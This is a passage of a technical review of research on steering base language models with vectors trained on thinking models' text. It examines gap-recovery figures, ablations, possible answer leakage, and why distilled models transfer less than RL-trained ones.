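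In the 2026 version, the smallest distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, instead scores higher than in other reports. It gets 93.4% on MATH500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the Qwen3 report gives 83.9% and *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured about 77.2% with a limit of 8,192 tokens. A tighter limit should lower a thinking model's score, especially since DeepSeek's training samples for these models averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The score may be higher because Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted unfinished answers if the correct value appeared somewhere in the reasoning, but this is a guess.

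The error would hardly matter for this pair. As long as the thinking model outscores the base model, the sign of the recovery depends on whether the hybrid beat the base. A hybrid that gained almost nothing has a recovery near zero with either score for the thinking model.

If the larger distilled models' scores were also too high, their recoveries would be too low, but only moderately. Suppose the gap for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH500 was 50 points and the thinking score was 10 points too high. The true gap would then be 40 points, and the recovery would rise from 14.8% to 18.5%. For the recovery to return to the 57.1% of October 2025, the gap would have to shrink to about a quarter of the assumed 50 points.

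For the RL-trained models, the thinking score may be too low. If the gap was 30 points and an ORZ model would have scored 10 points higher without the token limit, a recovery of 107% would fall to 80%, and 49% would fall to 37%. Even 37% would exceed the best result from a distilled model. But a grading error could also affect the base model and the hybrid, and the size of that effect can't be worked out from the thinking scores alone. Regrading all three sets of answers with one strict script would be an easy way to check.

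## Which parts of the method produce the gain?

The hybrids combine the trained vectors with the thinking model's choice of when to use them and which one to use. The October 2025 version also includes a search over steering settings. To find out which of these parts matter, Venhoff and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or randomise one part of a system and keep the rest. They ablated one pair of models in October 2025 and two in 2026. None of the three pairs includes a distilled model.

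### The October 2025 ablations

The October tests used Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500, the combination that had recovered 91% of its gap.

| What the hybrid used | Accuracy | Gain over the base model | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 63.4% | | |
| Bias vector alone | 76.8% | 13.4 points | 64% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 13.8 points | 66% |
| Bias vector and category vectors, category picked at random | 77.8% | 14.4 points | 69% |
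| Full method | 84.4% | 21.0 points | 100% |

The bias vector alone produces 13.4 of the 21.0 points (about 64%). Because it is a single vector, this part of the gain doesn't depend on the thinking model choosing a category. The category vectors, applied when the thinking model selects them, add the other 7.6 points, or 38 problems. That is about three standard errors, so this effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than the full gain.

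Both randomised hybrids score about the same as the bias vector alone. When the hybrid ignored the SAE and picked a category at random for each token, the category vectors added one point, or five problems, which could easily be chance. The category vectors therefore seem to help only when the hybrid uses the right one at the right time, as Venhoff and colleagues conclude.

The test with random vectors is weaker. These vectors all had a length of 1, so each of their 5,120 numbers averaged only about 0.014 in size. If the trained vectors are much longer, the random ones may have failed because they were too small to change many tokens, rather than because they pointed in the wrong direction. Random vectors of the same length as the trained ones would have been a fairer comparison.

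### What the bias vector changes

Venhoff and colleagues compared 500 pairs of MATH500 answers to see what the bias vector does. Each pair had one answer from the base model and one from the base model with only the bias vector. They showed the pairs to o4-mini in batches of 50 and asked it to identify consistent differences in style and structure, but not correctness. The base model usually wrote a bare list of numbered steps, went straight to formulas and sometimes left out context or checks. With the bias vector, its explanations were more self-contained and more like a teacher's.

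Most of the gain, 64%, came without choosing between kinds of reasoning step, which is the part of the method that the paper's title is about. That share isn't necessarily superficial, because a fuller explanation puts more intermediate results into the text, where later tokens can use them, and a check that the base model would have skipped may catch a mistake.

Even one word can have part of this effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with an RL-trained version on 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025. The RL-trained model usually starts with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", with no other help, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RL. The 35% is rough, since the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

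### Fewer settings to choose from

In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues also tested the smaller model pairs with fewer steering settings (coefficients and windows) to choose from. On GSM8K, recovery fell from 64.7% to zero for the distilled 14B model and from 56.1% to 36.8% for the distilled Llama-8B.

The Llama result is more informative than the dramatic-sounding 14B result, because the 14B hybrid had gained only 11 problems in the first place. Llama's gap was 45.6 points, so a recovery of 36.8% is a gain of about 17 points instead of 25.6. The larger search therefore accounted for about a third of the gain.

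More settings may help the hybrid for two reasons. They make it more likely that a suitable steering strength is available, and they produce more candidate tokens, so one is more likely to match what the thinking model would have written itself. The results fit both explanations, but only the second would weaken the claim that the base model does the reasoning. The 32B hybrids, which made large gains on MATH500, chose from only six coefficients, so they had less to gain from either effect.

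### The 2026 ablations

The 2026 version has no bias vector and no search, so its ablations are easier to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues ran them on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B.

| What the hybrid used | Gap recovered (ORZ-1.5B, then ORZ-32B) | Explanation that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | About 77% | |
| A random category | 20 to 28% | Any trained vector would do |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% | The vectors help wherever the hybrid adds them |
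| Random vectors | −28% and −13% | Any disturbance would help |
| The coefficient network alone | −8% and −1% | The network produces the gain without the vectors |

The random-category test is the most useful of these because it uses only trained vectors. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly just disturb the model, so trained vectors beat them easily. In 2026, a hybrid with random categories kept about a quarter to a third of the full recovery, whereas in October 2025 it kept 69% of the gain because of the bias vector. The recovery that remains in 2026 may come from features the category vectors share, such as style.

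Position matters too, although ORZ-32B still recovered 28% with random positions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with words instead of vectors. Their RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when they forced the base model to write "Wait" wherever it was about to put a heading straight after a formula, they interrupted good reasoning as well as bad, and its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

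These findings may not hold for distilled models. In the 2026 version, vectors from the distilled 32B model raised Qwen2.5-32B's GSM8K accuracy by nine points, but random categories might have done nearly as well. This is plausible for the distilled 14B model, because its hybrid used two of its five categories for almost all of its steering.

### Does the thinking model supply the answer?

The main objection to the approach is that a thinking model reads every token the hybrid writes. If the thinking model can solve the problem, its steering choices might convey the solution to the base model, whose own ability would then explain little of the gain.

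In the October 2025 version, the thinking model determines whether to steer and with which category, then selects the token from the candidates. This last step can supply an answer directly. For example, if the candidates include "5" and "6", the thinking model selects the number. None of the ablations removes this step alone. A simple control would have used the thinking model to select among the unsteered base model's top few tokens.

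In the 2026 version, the thinking model determines where to steer and which category to use, but the base model has to produce the token, so the thinking model contributes much less than in the other version. In both versions, the thinking model also generated the training text.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few vectors hold too little information to contain the answers. In a 32B model, each of the 15 vectors has 5,120 numbers, so together they have

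15 × 5,120 = 76,800

numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 1.2 million bits. A whole number below 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so even at 20 bits per answer, the answers to all 500 problems would fit in 10,000 bits. Lack of space is therefore not a good reason to rule out stored answers. A better one is that the researchers did not train the vectors on the test problems. Each vector also points in the same direction whatever the problem, so it has no way to give one answer here and another there.

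The 2026 version has many more trainable numbers, because of the coefficient network. This network has a layer of 512 units shared by all categories, followed by one output per category. With 15 categories and an input of 5,120 numbers, its size is

(5,120 × 512 + 512) + 15 × (512 + 1) = 2,629,647

or about 2.6 million, which is 34 times as many as in the vectors. The reply about "a few vectors" doesn't cover a network this large. The ablation does better, since the network recovered nothing by itself. The vectors and the network together also amount to less than 0.01% of the base model's 32 billion weights.

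A bigger weakness of the reply is that it counts only what the method stores before it sees a problem. The objection is about what the thinking model adds during the solution. Take a 600-token answer with 72 steered positions and 15 categories. The choice of positions could carry a little over 300 bits and the choice of categories up to

72 × log₂ 15 ≈ 280

bits. These are upper limits, and the real amounts must be far smaller because many of the choices are predictable. But an answer may need only 10 bits.

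The base model probably couldn't decode such a message, because nothing has trained it to. The calculation vector is the same whether the next digit should be 3 or 7. A simpler kind of leak is more plausible. Suppose the base model is about to complete "96 / 16 =" with "5". The thinking model predicts "6", so the models disagree and the hybrid steers. The vector doesn't contain "6", but if "6" was the base model's second choice, a push away from "5" may be enough to produce it. The thinking model's prediction would then have helped correct an arithmetic error, which requires more than identifying when to calculate.

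When a base model and its RL-trained version prefer different tokens, the RL-trained model often picks the base model's second choice. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and RL-trained models on MATH500. One pair was Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with PPO, an RL algorithm. This version was presumably ORZ-7B, as the Open-Reasoner-Zero models are the only PPO-trained Qwen2.5 models the study lists. The two models preferred different tokens at about 4% of positions, where the RL-trained model's choice ranked 2.39 on average among the base model's candidates. Because its choice can't rank first where the models disagree, an average of 2.39 means that at least 61% of these tokens were the base model's second choice.

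Always taking the base model's second choice at a disagreement would therefore often produce the RL-trained model's token without any vectors. This rule might not raise accuracy, since the tokens it misses could matter most, but it would be a stronger baseline than random vectors.

The ablations give some evidence that the leak isn't the whole explanation. With a random category, the hybrid should still benefit from knowing where the models disagree, but it recovered only 20 to 28% of the gap. If only the push away from the base model's first choice mattered, the wrong vector should have worked almost as well as the right one. The test is imperfect because a vector for announcing the final answer may push a calculation toward an irrelevant word instead of the second-best number. Even so, choosing the right category clearly adds to the gain beyond knowing where the models disagree.

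### When the other model writes the tokens itself

In guided decoding, a second model contributes tokens directly. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, had a large base model write until the probability of its top token fell below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller model, trained to follow instructions, then wrote one word and the base model continued. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens, similar to the share that the hybrids steer. The results on GSM8K were:

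| Base model | Small helper | Base model alone | Helper alone | Both together | Large instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.0% | 25.5% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemma-2-27b | Gemma-2-2b-it | 6.7% | 63.8% | 74.6% | 85.4% |

Replacing the thinking model with the large instruction-tuned model in the formula gives a gap recovery of 94% for Llama and 86% for Gemma. So a method can recover most of a gap with few interventions and no reasoning categories. The base models' very low scores help to explain this. In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the model must work out how many don't make it. Llama-2-70b immediately answered 21. When a helper (here the 13B chat model) contributed phrases such as "So, let's", Llama-2-70b worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17. The 2026 hybrids may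 have gained from the same effect, since their base models also start from a bare prompt.

In the Llama result, though, the helper can't have supplied all of the answers, because the two models together solved far more problems than the helper could alone. In the central study, the thinking model might have supplied them all, since it is usually more accurate than the hybrid. One could test this by steering a large base model with a weak thinking model, such as Qwen2.5-32B with ORZ-0.5B. If the hybrid solved many problems that ORZ-0.5B could not, the base model would have to be supplying those answers.

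The risk is greatest when the helper is the stronger model, as it was in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

### The missing control: inserting the thinking model's token

The central study doesn't test inserting the thinking model's own token at each position where the hybrid would steer. That test would show how much intervening at those positions improves performance when the base model doesn't have to produce the token.

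Part of the 2026 version's result is predictable. If both models always chose their most probable token, the hybrid would write the shared token where they agree and the thinking model's token where they disagree. Its text would be identical to what the thinking model writes alone from the same prompt, so the hybrid would recover 100% of the gap.

Akgül and colleagues ran almost this experiment. They inserted the RL-trained model's token wherever the base model disagreed with it, and matched the RL-trained model's MATH500 accuracy exactly for all four model pairs. Because their decoding was deterministic, this result follows almost entirely from the setup, though they take it as evidence that a few tokens cause the entire gain. Their other test is more informative, because inserting random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than leaving the base model unmodified,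 which shows that the choice of token matters.

The control would be more useful for the October version, where the SAE chose the positions and an exact copy was not guaranteed. For the 2026 version, it would be better to measure how often the steered base model writes the thinking model's token at a disagreement. The vectors reproduce the thinking model's choices in detail if this happens nearly every time. If the steered model often writes something else and still solves the problem, the base model is contributing more of its own reasoning.

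The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is less circular, because they sampled from the base model wherever the two models' top tokens agreed. Inserting the RL-trained model's token at the other positions, about 4% of them all, raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RL-trained model scored 19.3%, so the insertions recovered 90.5% of the gain. On MATH500, three model pairs recovered between 86.5% and 106.6%.

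They also tried inserting the base model's own top token at the same positions, to see whether it helps merely to stop sampling there. All the hybrids in this comparison start with "Alright":

| What goes in at later disagreements | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% |
| The base model's top token | 14.7% |
| The RL-trained model's top token | 18.4% |

Most of the additional gain therefore comes from the RL-trained model's choice of token. Zhang and colleagues examined these tokens in 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of 9,099 replacements that changed the text, about 75% were ordinary content words and only 2.2% were numbers. That is still about five numbers per solution, and one corrected number can decide the answer, so inserting tokens can transfer part of the calculation. In the 2026 hybrid, the base model would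 have to find the corrected numbers itself, which makes steering a better test of what the base model can do than inserting tokens.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of ORZ-32B, and a different RL-trained version of it. On AIME 2024, inserting about 38 of the RL-trained model's tokens per answer raised the base model's score from 8.2% to over 25%, roughly the RL-trained model's own level. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens per answer lowered the RL-trained model's score from 25.5% to about 8%, though most of those tokens looked reasonable to a human reader. A few positions can evidently make a large difference in either direction, so it is unsurprising that the 2026 hybrids did much worse with random positions.

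### The missing control: a small fine-tune

The central study also doesn't compare steering with a small fine-tune of the base model on the same training text. Venhoff and colleagues consider steering important because it leaves the weights unchanged and adds so little. But if an equally small change to the weights worked as well, the success of steering would be weaker evidence about separate reasoning mechanisms and their timing.

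Akgül and colleagues tested a somewhat larger change. They trained LoRA adapters to match the RL-trained models' next-token probabilities, using answers to only 100 problems. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base models. With them, the base models matched the RL-trained models' accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K for all four pairs, without using reasoning categories or running a thinking model during generation.

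The researchers also removed the RL-trained model from the training, so no thinking model could have supplied the answers. They sampled 20 answers to each of 50 problems from the base model itself, and trained an adapter to favour the choices in correct answers over those in wrong ones at positions where the base model was uncertain. On MATH500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 43.6% for ORZ-1.5B under the same test conditions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.6% to 70.6%, slightly below ORZ-7B's 73.2%.

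These results support the broad claim that a base model needs only a small change to reason much better, but not the narrower claim that the change consists of triggering a handful of mechanisms at the right time. The adapters worked without being divided into separate mechanisms. One could test the narrower claim by fine-tuning the base model on the 2026 training text, with about as many trainable parameters as the hybrid has, and evaluating both with the same prompt and grader. The distilled pairs would be especially useful to include, because if fine-tuning succeeded where steering failed, the training text would have been good enough and the limit would lie in what the vectors can express.

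## Why do distilled models transfer less than RL-trained models?

In the 2026 version, Venhoff and colleagues explain the difference by elimination. They argue that the categories are about equally good for distilled and RL-trained models, and that models of similar size get similar benchmark scores. That leaves the vectors, the hybrid's other part, as the likely source of the difference. If vectors can make a base model reason like its RL-trained version but not like its distilled version, the base model presumably lacks some skills that the distilled model uses.

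The difference in training methods may explain the gap. RL strengthens answers that the model wrote itself, so it may mostly teach the model when to use skills it already has. Distillation trains the model to imitate a teacher, which may reason in ways the base model never learned. In their lay summary, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation had taught the models "genuinely new skills".

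### Three thinking models from one base model

The best evidence comes from Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers steered with vectors from three different thinking models. These are the MATH500 results from the 2026 version:

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 20.7 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 5.4 points |
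| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 5.4 points |

The ORZ-32B hybrid solved about 77 more problems than the R1-Distill hybrid. That gap is more than five standard errors, so chance in the choice of test problems can't explain it. Both hybrids use the same base model, and the two thinking models score within two points of each other.

The missing step-by-step instruction is also less of a concern on MATH500 than on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-32B scored about the same on MATH500 with the instruction in October 2025 as without it in 2026, so the ORZ-32B vectors probably raised the score more than adding the instruction would have.

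Still, this compares only one RL-trained model with one distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues also present the 1.5B models as a size-matched comparison, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while ORZ-1.5B is built on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 66.5% without steering, higher than both the ORZ-1.5B hybrid (55.2%) and ORZ-1.5B (58.6%). A difference in recovery between these pairs could easily come from the base models.

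### Are the categories and scores comparable?

The evidence for equally good categories is weak, because the quality scores are comparable only within a model.

The 32B hybrids also use their categories differently. On GSM8K, 39% of the steering with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B uses the Problem Framing vector. Like the Problem Restatement vector of the distilled 14B model, this vector may capture general style more than the step it is named after. On MATH500, the three most common categories cover 78% of steered positions with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 58% with ORZ-32B. The hybrid may therefore select reasoning steps less precisely when it follows the distilled model.

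Distilled and RL-trained models can fairly be assumed to have similar benchmark scores at 32B, but not at 1.5B. On MATH500, the RL-trained ORZ-1.5B scores 58.6%, while the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scores 93.4%. The RL-trained model therefore has a much smaller advantage over its base model for steering to reproduce.

The small ORZ models have inflated recovery figures because they score only a little higher than their base models. ORZ-0.5B scores 36.6% on MATH500, which is 9.3 points above its base model. Its hybrid gained 8.9 points, or about 95% of that gap. A gain of only 5.4 points, the same as that of the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, would still have been 58% of the gap.

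But the ceiling doesn't cause the difference. The four ORZ hybrids gained between 8.9 and 20.7 points on MATH500, while the four distilled hybrids gained between 0.8 and 6.1. On both MATH500 and GSM8K, the smallest gain from an RL-trained model was larger than the biggest gain from a distilled one.

### What the held-out loss measures

As further evidence, Venhoff and colleagues measured the trained vectors' loss on 995 validation questions, MATH500, and 500 GSM8K problems, none of which were used to train the vectors. On all three, the loss settled at a much lower value for the ORZ models than for the distilled ones, with QwQ-32B in between. The researchers infer that the ORZ vectors are better at inducing the thinking model's reasoning steps.

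A low final loss can also come from a low starting point. Suppose that at a typical disagreement, the base model gives ORZ-32B's token a probability of 25% and the distilled model's token 2%. If steering raises these to 50% and 20%, the losses change as follows:

ORZ-32B: −log 0.25 = 1.39 before steering, −log 0.50 = 0.69 after

Distilled model: −log 0.02 = 3.91 before steering, −log 0.20 = 1.61 after

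In this example, the distilled model's vector lowers the loss by 2.30, compared with 0.69 for the RL-trained model's vector, yet the distilled model ends with the higher loss. The example is invented, but Akgül and colleagues' finding about second choices suggests that RL-trained models do tend to start closer to their base models. The reduction from the unsteered loss would therefore be a better measure of how well the vectors work.

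In their abstract, Venhoff and colleagues describe the loss and the recovery as two independent findings. But these are different measurements of the same vectors, trained on the same text, so both results will be worse if the distilled model's text is hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to skill.

### Is the teacher's style the obstacle?

Distilled models write very differently from their base models. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 920 old AIME problems. They compared the distilled model's answers with those of the base model and several RL-trained versions of the base model, including ORZ-32B. The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", as DeepSeek-R1 does. The base model and the RL-trained models rarely used these words and mostly wrote formal, step-by-step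 solutions.

The loss used to train the steering vectors does not separate reasoning style from reasoning skill, so the vectors may mostly make the base model produce words typical of that style, with little effect on accuracy.

To see how much such words matter, Hu and colleagues prevented their distilled model from writing them:

| Benchmark | Distilled model | With the words banned |
|---|---|---|
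| MATH500 | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 61.2% | 50.3% |

On MATH500, where the central study tests its hybrids, the ban lowered accuracy by only about two points. A hybrid could therefore fail to reproduce most of the distilled model's distinctive words without losing much accuracy. However, the distilled model had learned more than these words. When it could not write "wait" or "alternatively", it sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts. GPT-4o still counted 2.8 new angles or attempts per MATH500 answer under the ban, compared with 5.4 without it and fewer than one for the base model.

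SFT also changes the base model's predictions at more positions in the text than RL does. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one RL method and more than 98% with another. SFT changed many more positions, throughout the answer.

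*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. It found that, among the many ways to do a new task well, RL tends to settle on one that changes the model's output probabilities little. RL favours such solutions because the model learns from its own answers. SFT has no such preference, because its target text can be arbitrarily far from what the model would write.

Distance alone could lower a hybrid's accuracy. On MATH500, the hybrid steers about 12% of tokens with ORZ-32B and 23% with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In a 600-token answer, that is 72 and 138 steered tokens. Suppose each steered token has a 0.5% chance of ruining the solution, whichever model the vector comes from. The chance that none of them does so is

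0.995⁷² ≈ 70% for ORZ-32B

0.995¹³⁸ ≈ 50% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B

The distilled hybrid would do worse even though its vectors were just as reliable. High recovery for the ORZ models may therefore show mainly that they stayed close to their base models. That fits the idea that RL teaches models when to use reasoning skills, but low recovery for the distilled models doesn't show that the base model lacks their skills.

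### Did the token limit cut off the distilled models?

The vectors learned only from the first 2,048 tokens of each solution the thinking models wrote. This seems to put distilled models at a disadvantage, since DeepSeek trained them on much longer samples. A solution cut off this early may be missing its final checks and answer.

At 32B, though, the limit probably affected both kinds of model. On MATH500, Hu and colleagues measured an average of 4,239 tokens per answer for their distilled model and 4,230 for ORZ-32B. The central study used a different distilled model, and similar averages can come from different distributions, for example if ORZ-32B wrote many short answers and a few very long ones. But on this evidence, answer length is a weak explanation for the gap between the 5.4-point and 20.7-point gains.

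### Are the vectors too weak a tool?

Venhoff and colleagues concede in their discussion that recovery may be low for distilled models because of how they optimised the vectors, rather than because the models learned new skills. That possibility leaves open the main conclusion about distillation in their abstract.

Their own October 2025 results are a reason to take it seriously. With the older method, vectors from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised the same base model's MATH500 accuracy by 15.2 points, compared with 5.4 with the newer method. Even if the older method's search over candidate tokens accounts for part of the difference, the recovery clearly depends on the method as well as on what the base model can do.

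A slightly stronger tool can reproduce much of the effect of distillation. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a very small adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. If a weight matrix W normally turns an input **x** into W**x**, a rank-1 adapter changes the output to

W**x** + (**a** · **x**)**b**

where **a** and **b** are trained vectors. The product **a** · **x** is a single number, so the adapter adds a fixed direction **b** with a strength that depends on the context. This resembles the 2026 steering method. But the adapter acts on 448 matrices across all 64 layers, while the category vectors act at one layer.

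Venhoff and colleagues cite this result alongside evidence that base models have latent reasoning abilities. The adapter's training data makes it especially relevant to distillation, because it consisted of 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model, yet it recovered most of the gain from fine-tuning all the weights on the same traces:

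| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tune | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

So a model can sometimes learn from a teacher's text without changing much. This result doesn't apply directly to the central study, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already received further training and scored 83.4% on MATH500 before the adapter was added. The R1-Distill models were also trained on roughly 800,000 samples, far more than the adapter's thousand traces, and may have learned more from them.

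The experiment by Hu and colleagues partly addresses the first concern because it started from the base model. After fine-tuning on 920 solutions, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 93.8% on MATH500 and from 16.8% to 61.2% on AIME 2024. ORZ-32B scored 90.7% and 41.9% on the same tests. The 920 examples can't have taught the model most of the mathematics it needed, and about 15% of them were wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1. But they could have taught it a few general habits, such as trying another approach when stuck. Whether such a habit counts as a new skill or as better use of an old one is partly a matter of definition.

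Steering can fail even when a small change to the weights succeeds. The adapter worked well, but when Ward and colleagues tried using its directions as steering vectors, the results were inconclusive. The vectors had little visible effect until they were more than 50 times as strong as normal activations, and then the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

The choice of layer may matter too. Removing the adapter's components changed the model's predictions most at layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, while Venhoff and colleagues add their vectors much earlier, at around layer 24. Later layers may have a larger effect only because they are closer to the output, but steering the distilled models at several depths would be an obvious experiment.

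Small updates may also suit RL better than SFT in general. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K while changing only a handful of numbers:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

They argue that SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of an example, relevant or not. RL provides information only about which answers were right, so the model has much less to store. By this reasoning, a model limited to a small update can fail to learn from a teacher's text even when it has the necessary skills.

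The parallel with the central study is imperfect because Venhoff and colleagues train all their vectors, including those for the ORZ models, by next-token prediction. The training text differs, however. An ORZ model's text is close to what the base model would write, so there are fewer unfamiliar details to learn. Morris and colleagues caution that SFT may behave differently on text that the model being trained wrote itself.

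### What QwQ-32B adds

Venhoff and colleagues first classed QwQ-32B as an RL-trained model but now class it as mixed, because its developers used SFT and then RL. The hybrid with QwQ-32B gained 5.4 points on MATH500, as did the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

This fits the researchers' explanation if SFT installs new skills and the later RL leaves them in place. It fits the style explanation equally well, since RL would also keep most of the style learned during SFT. Either way, ending training with RL isn't enough for high recovery. The four ORZ models were all trained by applying RL directly to the base model.

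The new classification makes QwQ-32B less useful as a test. Its low recovery would have been better evidence for the researchers' theory if they had predicted it from the model's training history before measuring it.

### Does RL add new abilities?

Other researchers have asked the same question without steering. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

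pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average with 1 attempt | 11% | 40% |
| Average with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

RL has made this model much more accurate on a single attempt but reduced the total number of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

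Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's successful answers to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved least often, and for 24 of those problems at least one had sound reasoning. Text from an RL-trained 7B model was also highly probable under its base model, though they checked this on only two problems.

By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns from the teacher, whereas current RL methods cannot go beyond the base model. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) similarly reports that RL reduces the variety of incorrect solutions and that SFT increases the variety of correct ones.

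These findings support Venhoff and colleagues' account better for RL than for distillation, and they don't depend on vectors, categories or a hybrid. A base model that sometimes solves a problem with sound reasoning has the skills to do so. If it fails in every attempt, it may lack a skill, or it may use the right combination of skills too rarely to show up in a few hundred attempts.

The claim about RL is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for RL with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger RL runs would surpass the base model, and they did not test the ORZ models. Hu and colleagues gave the models eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and measured 65.9% for ORZ-32B and 46.9% for its base model. Eight attempts may be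 too few for the base model to catch up, so these scores neither contradict Yue and colleagues nor show that ORZ-32B follows the pattern they found.

Token-level evidence mostly supports the view that RL selects from options the base model already considers plausible. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues examined positions where RL had substantially changed the token probabilities. The RL-trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with one RL method and more than 90% with another. They add that the rare cases in which RL promotes an unlikely token may still be important. A long solution can contain several such tokens, and even a series of individually plausible tokens can form a solution that the base model would almost never write.

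There is fairly strong evidence that the kind of RL used in these studies mostly improves how models use skills they already have. The evidence that distillation adds new skills is weaker, and the failed steering vectors add little to it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would vary the reasoning and the style separately while keeping the base model and training method the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar approach that Shenfeld and colleagues took to study the difference between RL and SFT. They separated the source of the training text from the use of wrong answers to push probabilities down.

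Researchers could make four distilled models by fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions to the same problems. Two copies would learn from ORZ-32B's solutions and two from DeepSeek-R1's. In each pair, one copy would train on the original text and the other on a version that a language model had rewritten in the style of the other source model, keeping every step, check and abandoned attempt. The experiment could be small, since Hu and colleagues needed only 920 solutions. The researchers would then train vectors and build a hybrid for each copy.

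| Reasoning | Style | Recovery if new skills are the obstacle | Recovery if style is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | ORZ-32B | High | High |
| ORZ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | High | Low |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ORZ-32B | Low | High |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Low | Low |

If recovery were low even for the copy with ORZ-32B's reasoning and style, neither explanation would be enough, and SFT itself would be the likely cause. The solutions would need to fit within the token limit, and the results should include raw accuracies in case one copy learned much more than another.

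To test the strength of the vectors, researchers could train a rank-1 adapter on the 2026 training text from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and evaluate it with the same prompt and grader as the hybrid. If the adapter recovered most of the gap, the vectors would be the likely bottleneck. Since the adapter might also teach the model a new skill, they should sample the unmodified base model several hundred times on the problems that the hybrid fails. If the base model sometimes solves a problem with sound reasoning, it already had the skills for that problem.

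## Do single behaviours such as backtracking transfer to the base model?

Backtracking is a good test of whether distillation adds a new skill, because distilled models do it often and base models rarely do. Ward and colleagues' steering vectors made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtrack more but did not have this effect in its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The central study also uses this pair of models, and Venhoff and Nanda worked on both studies.

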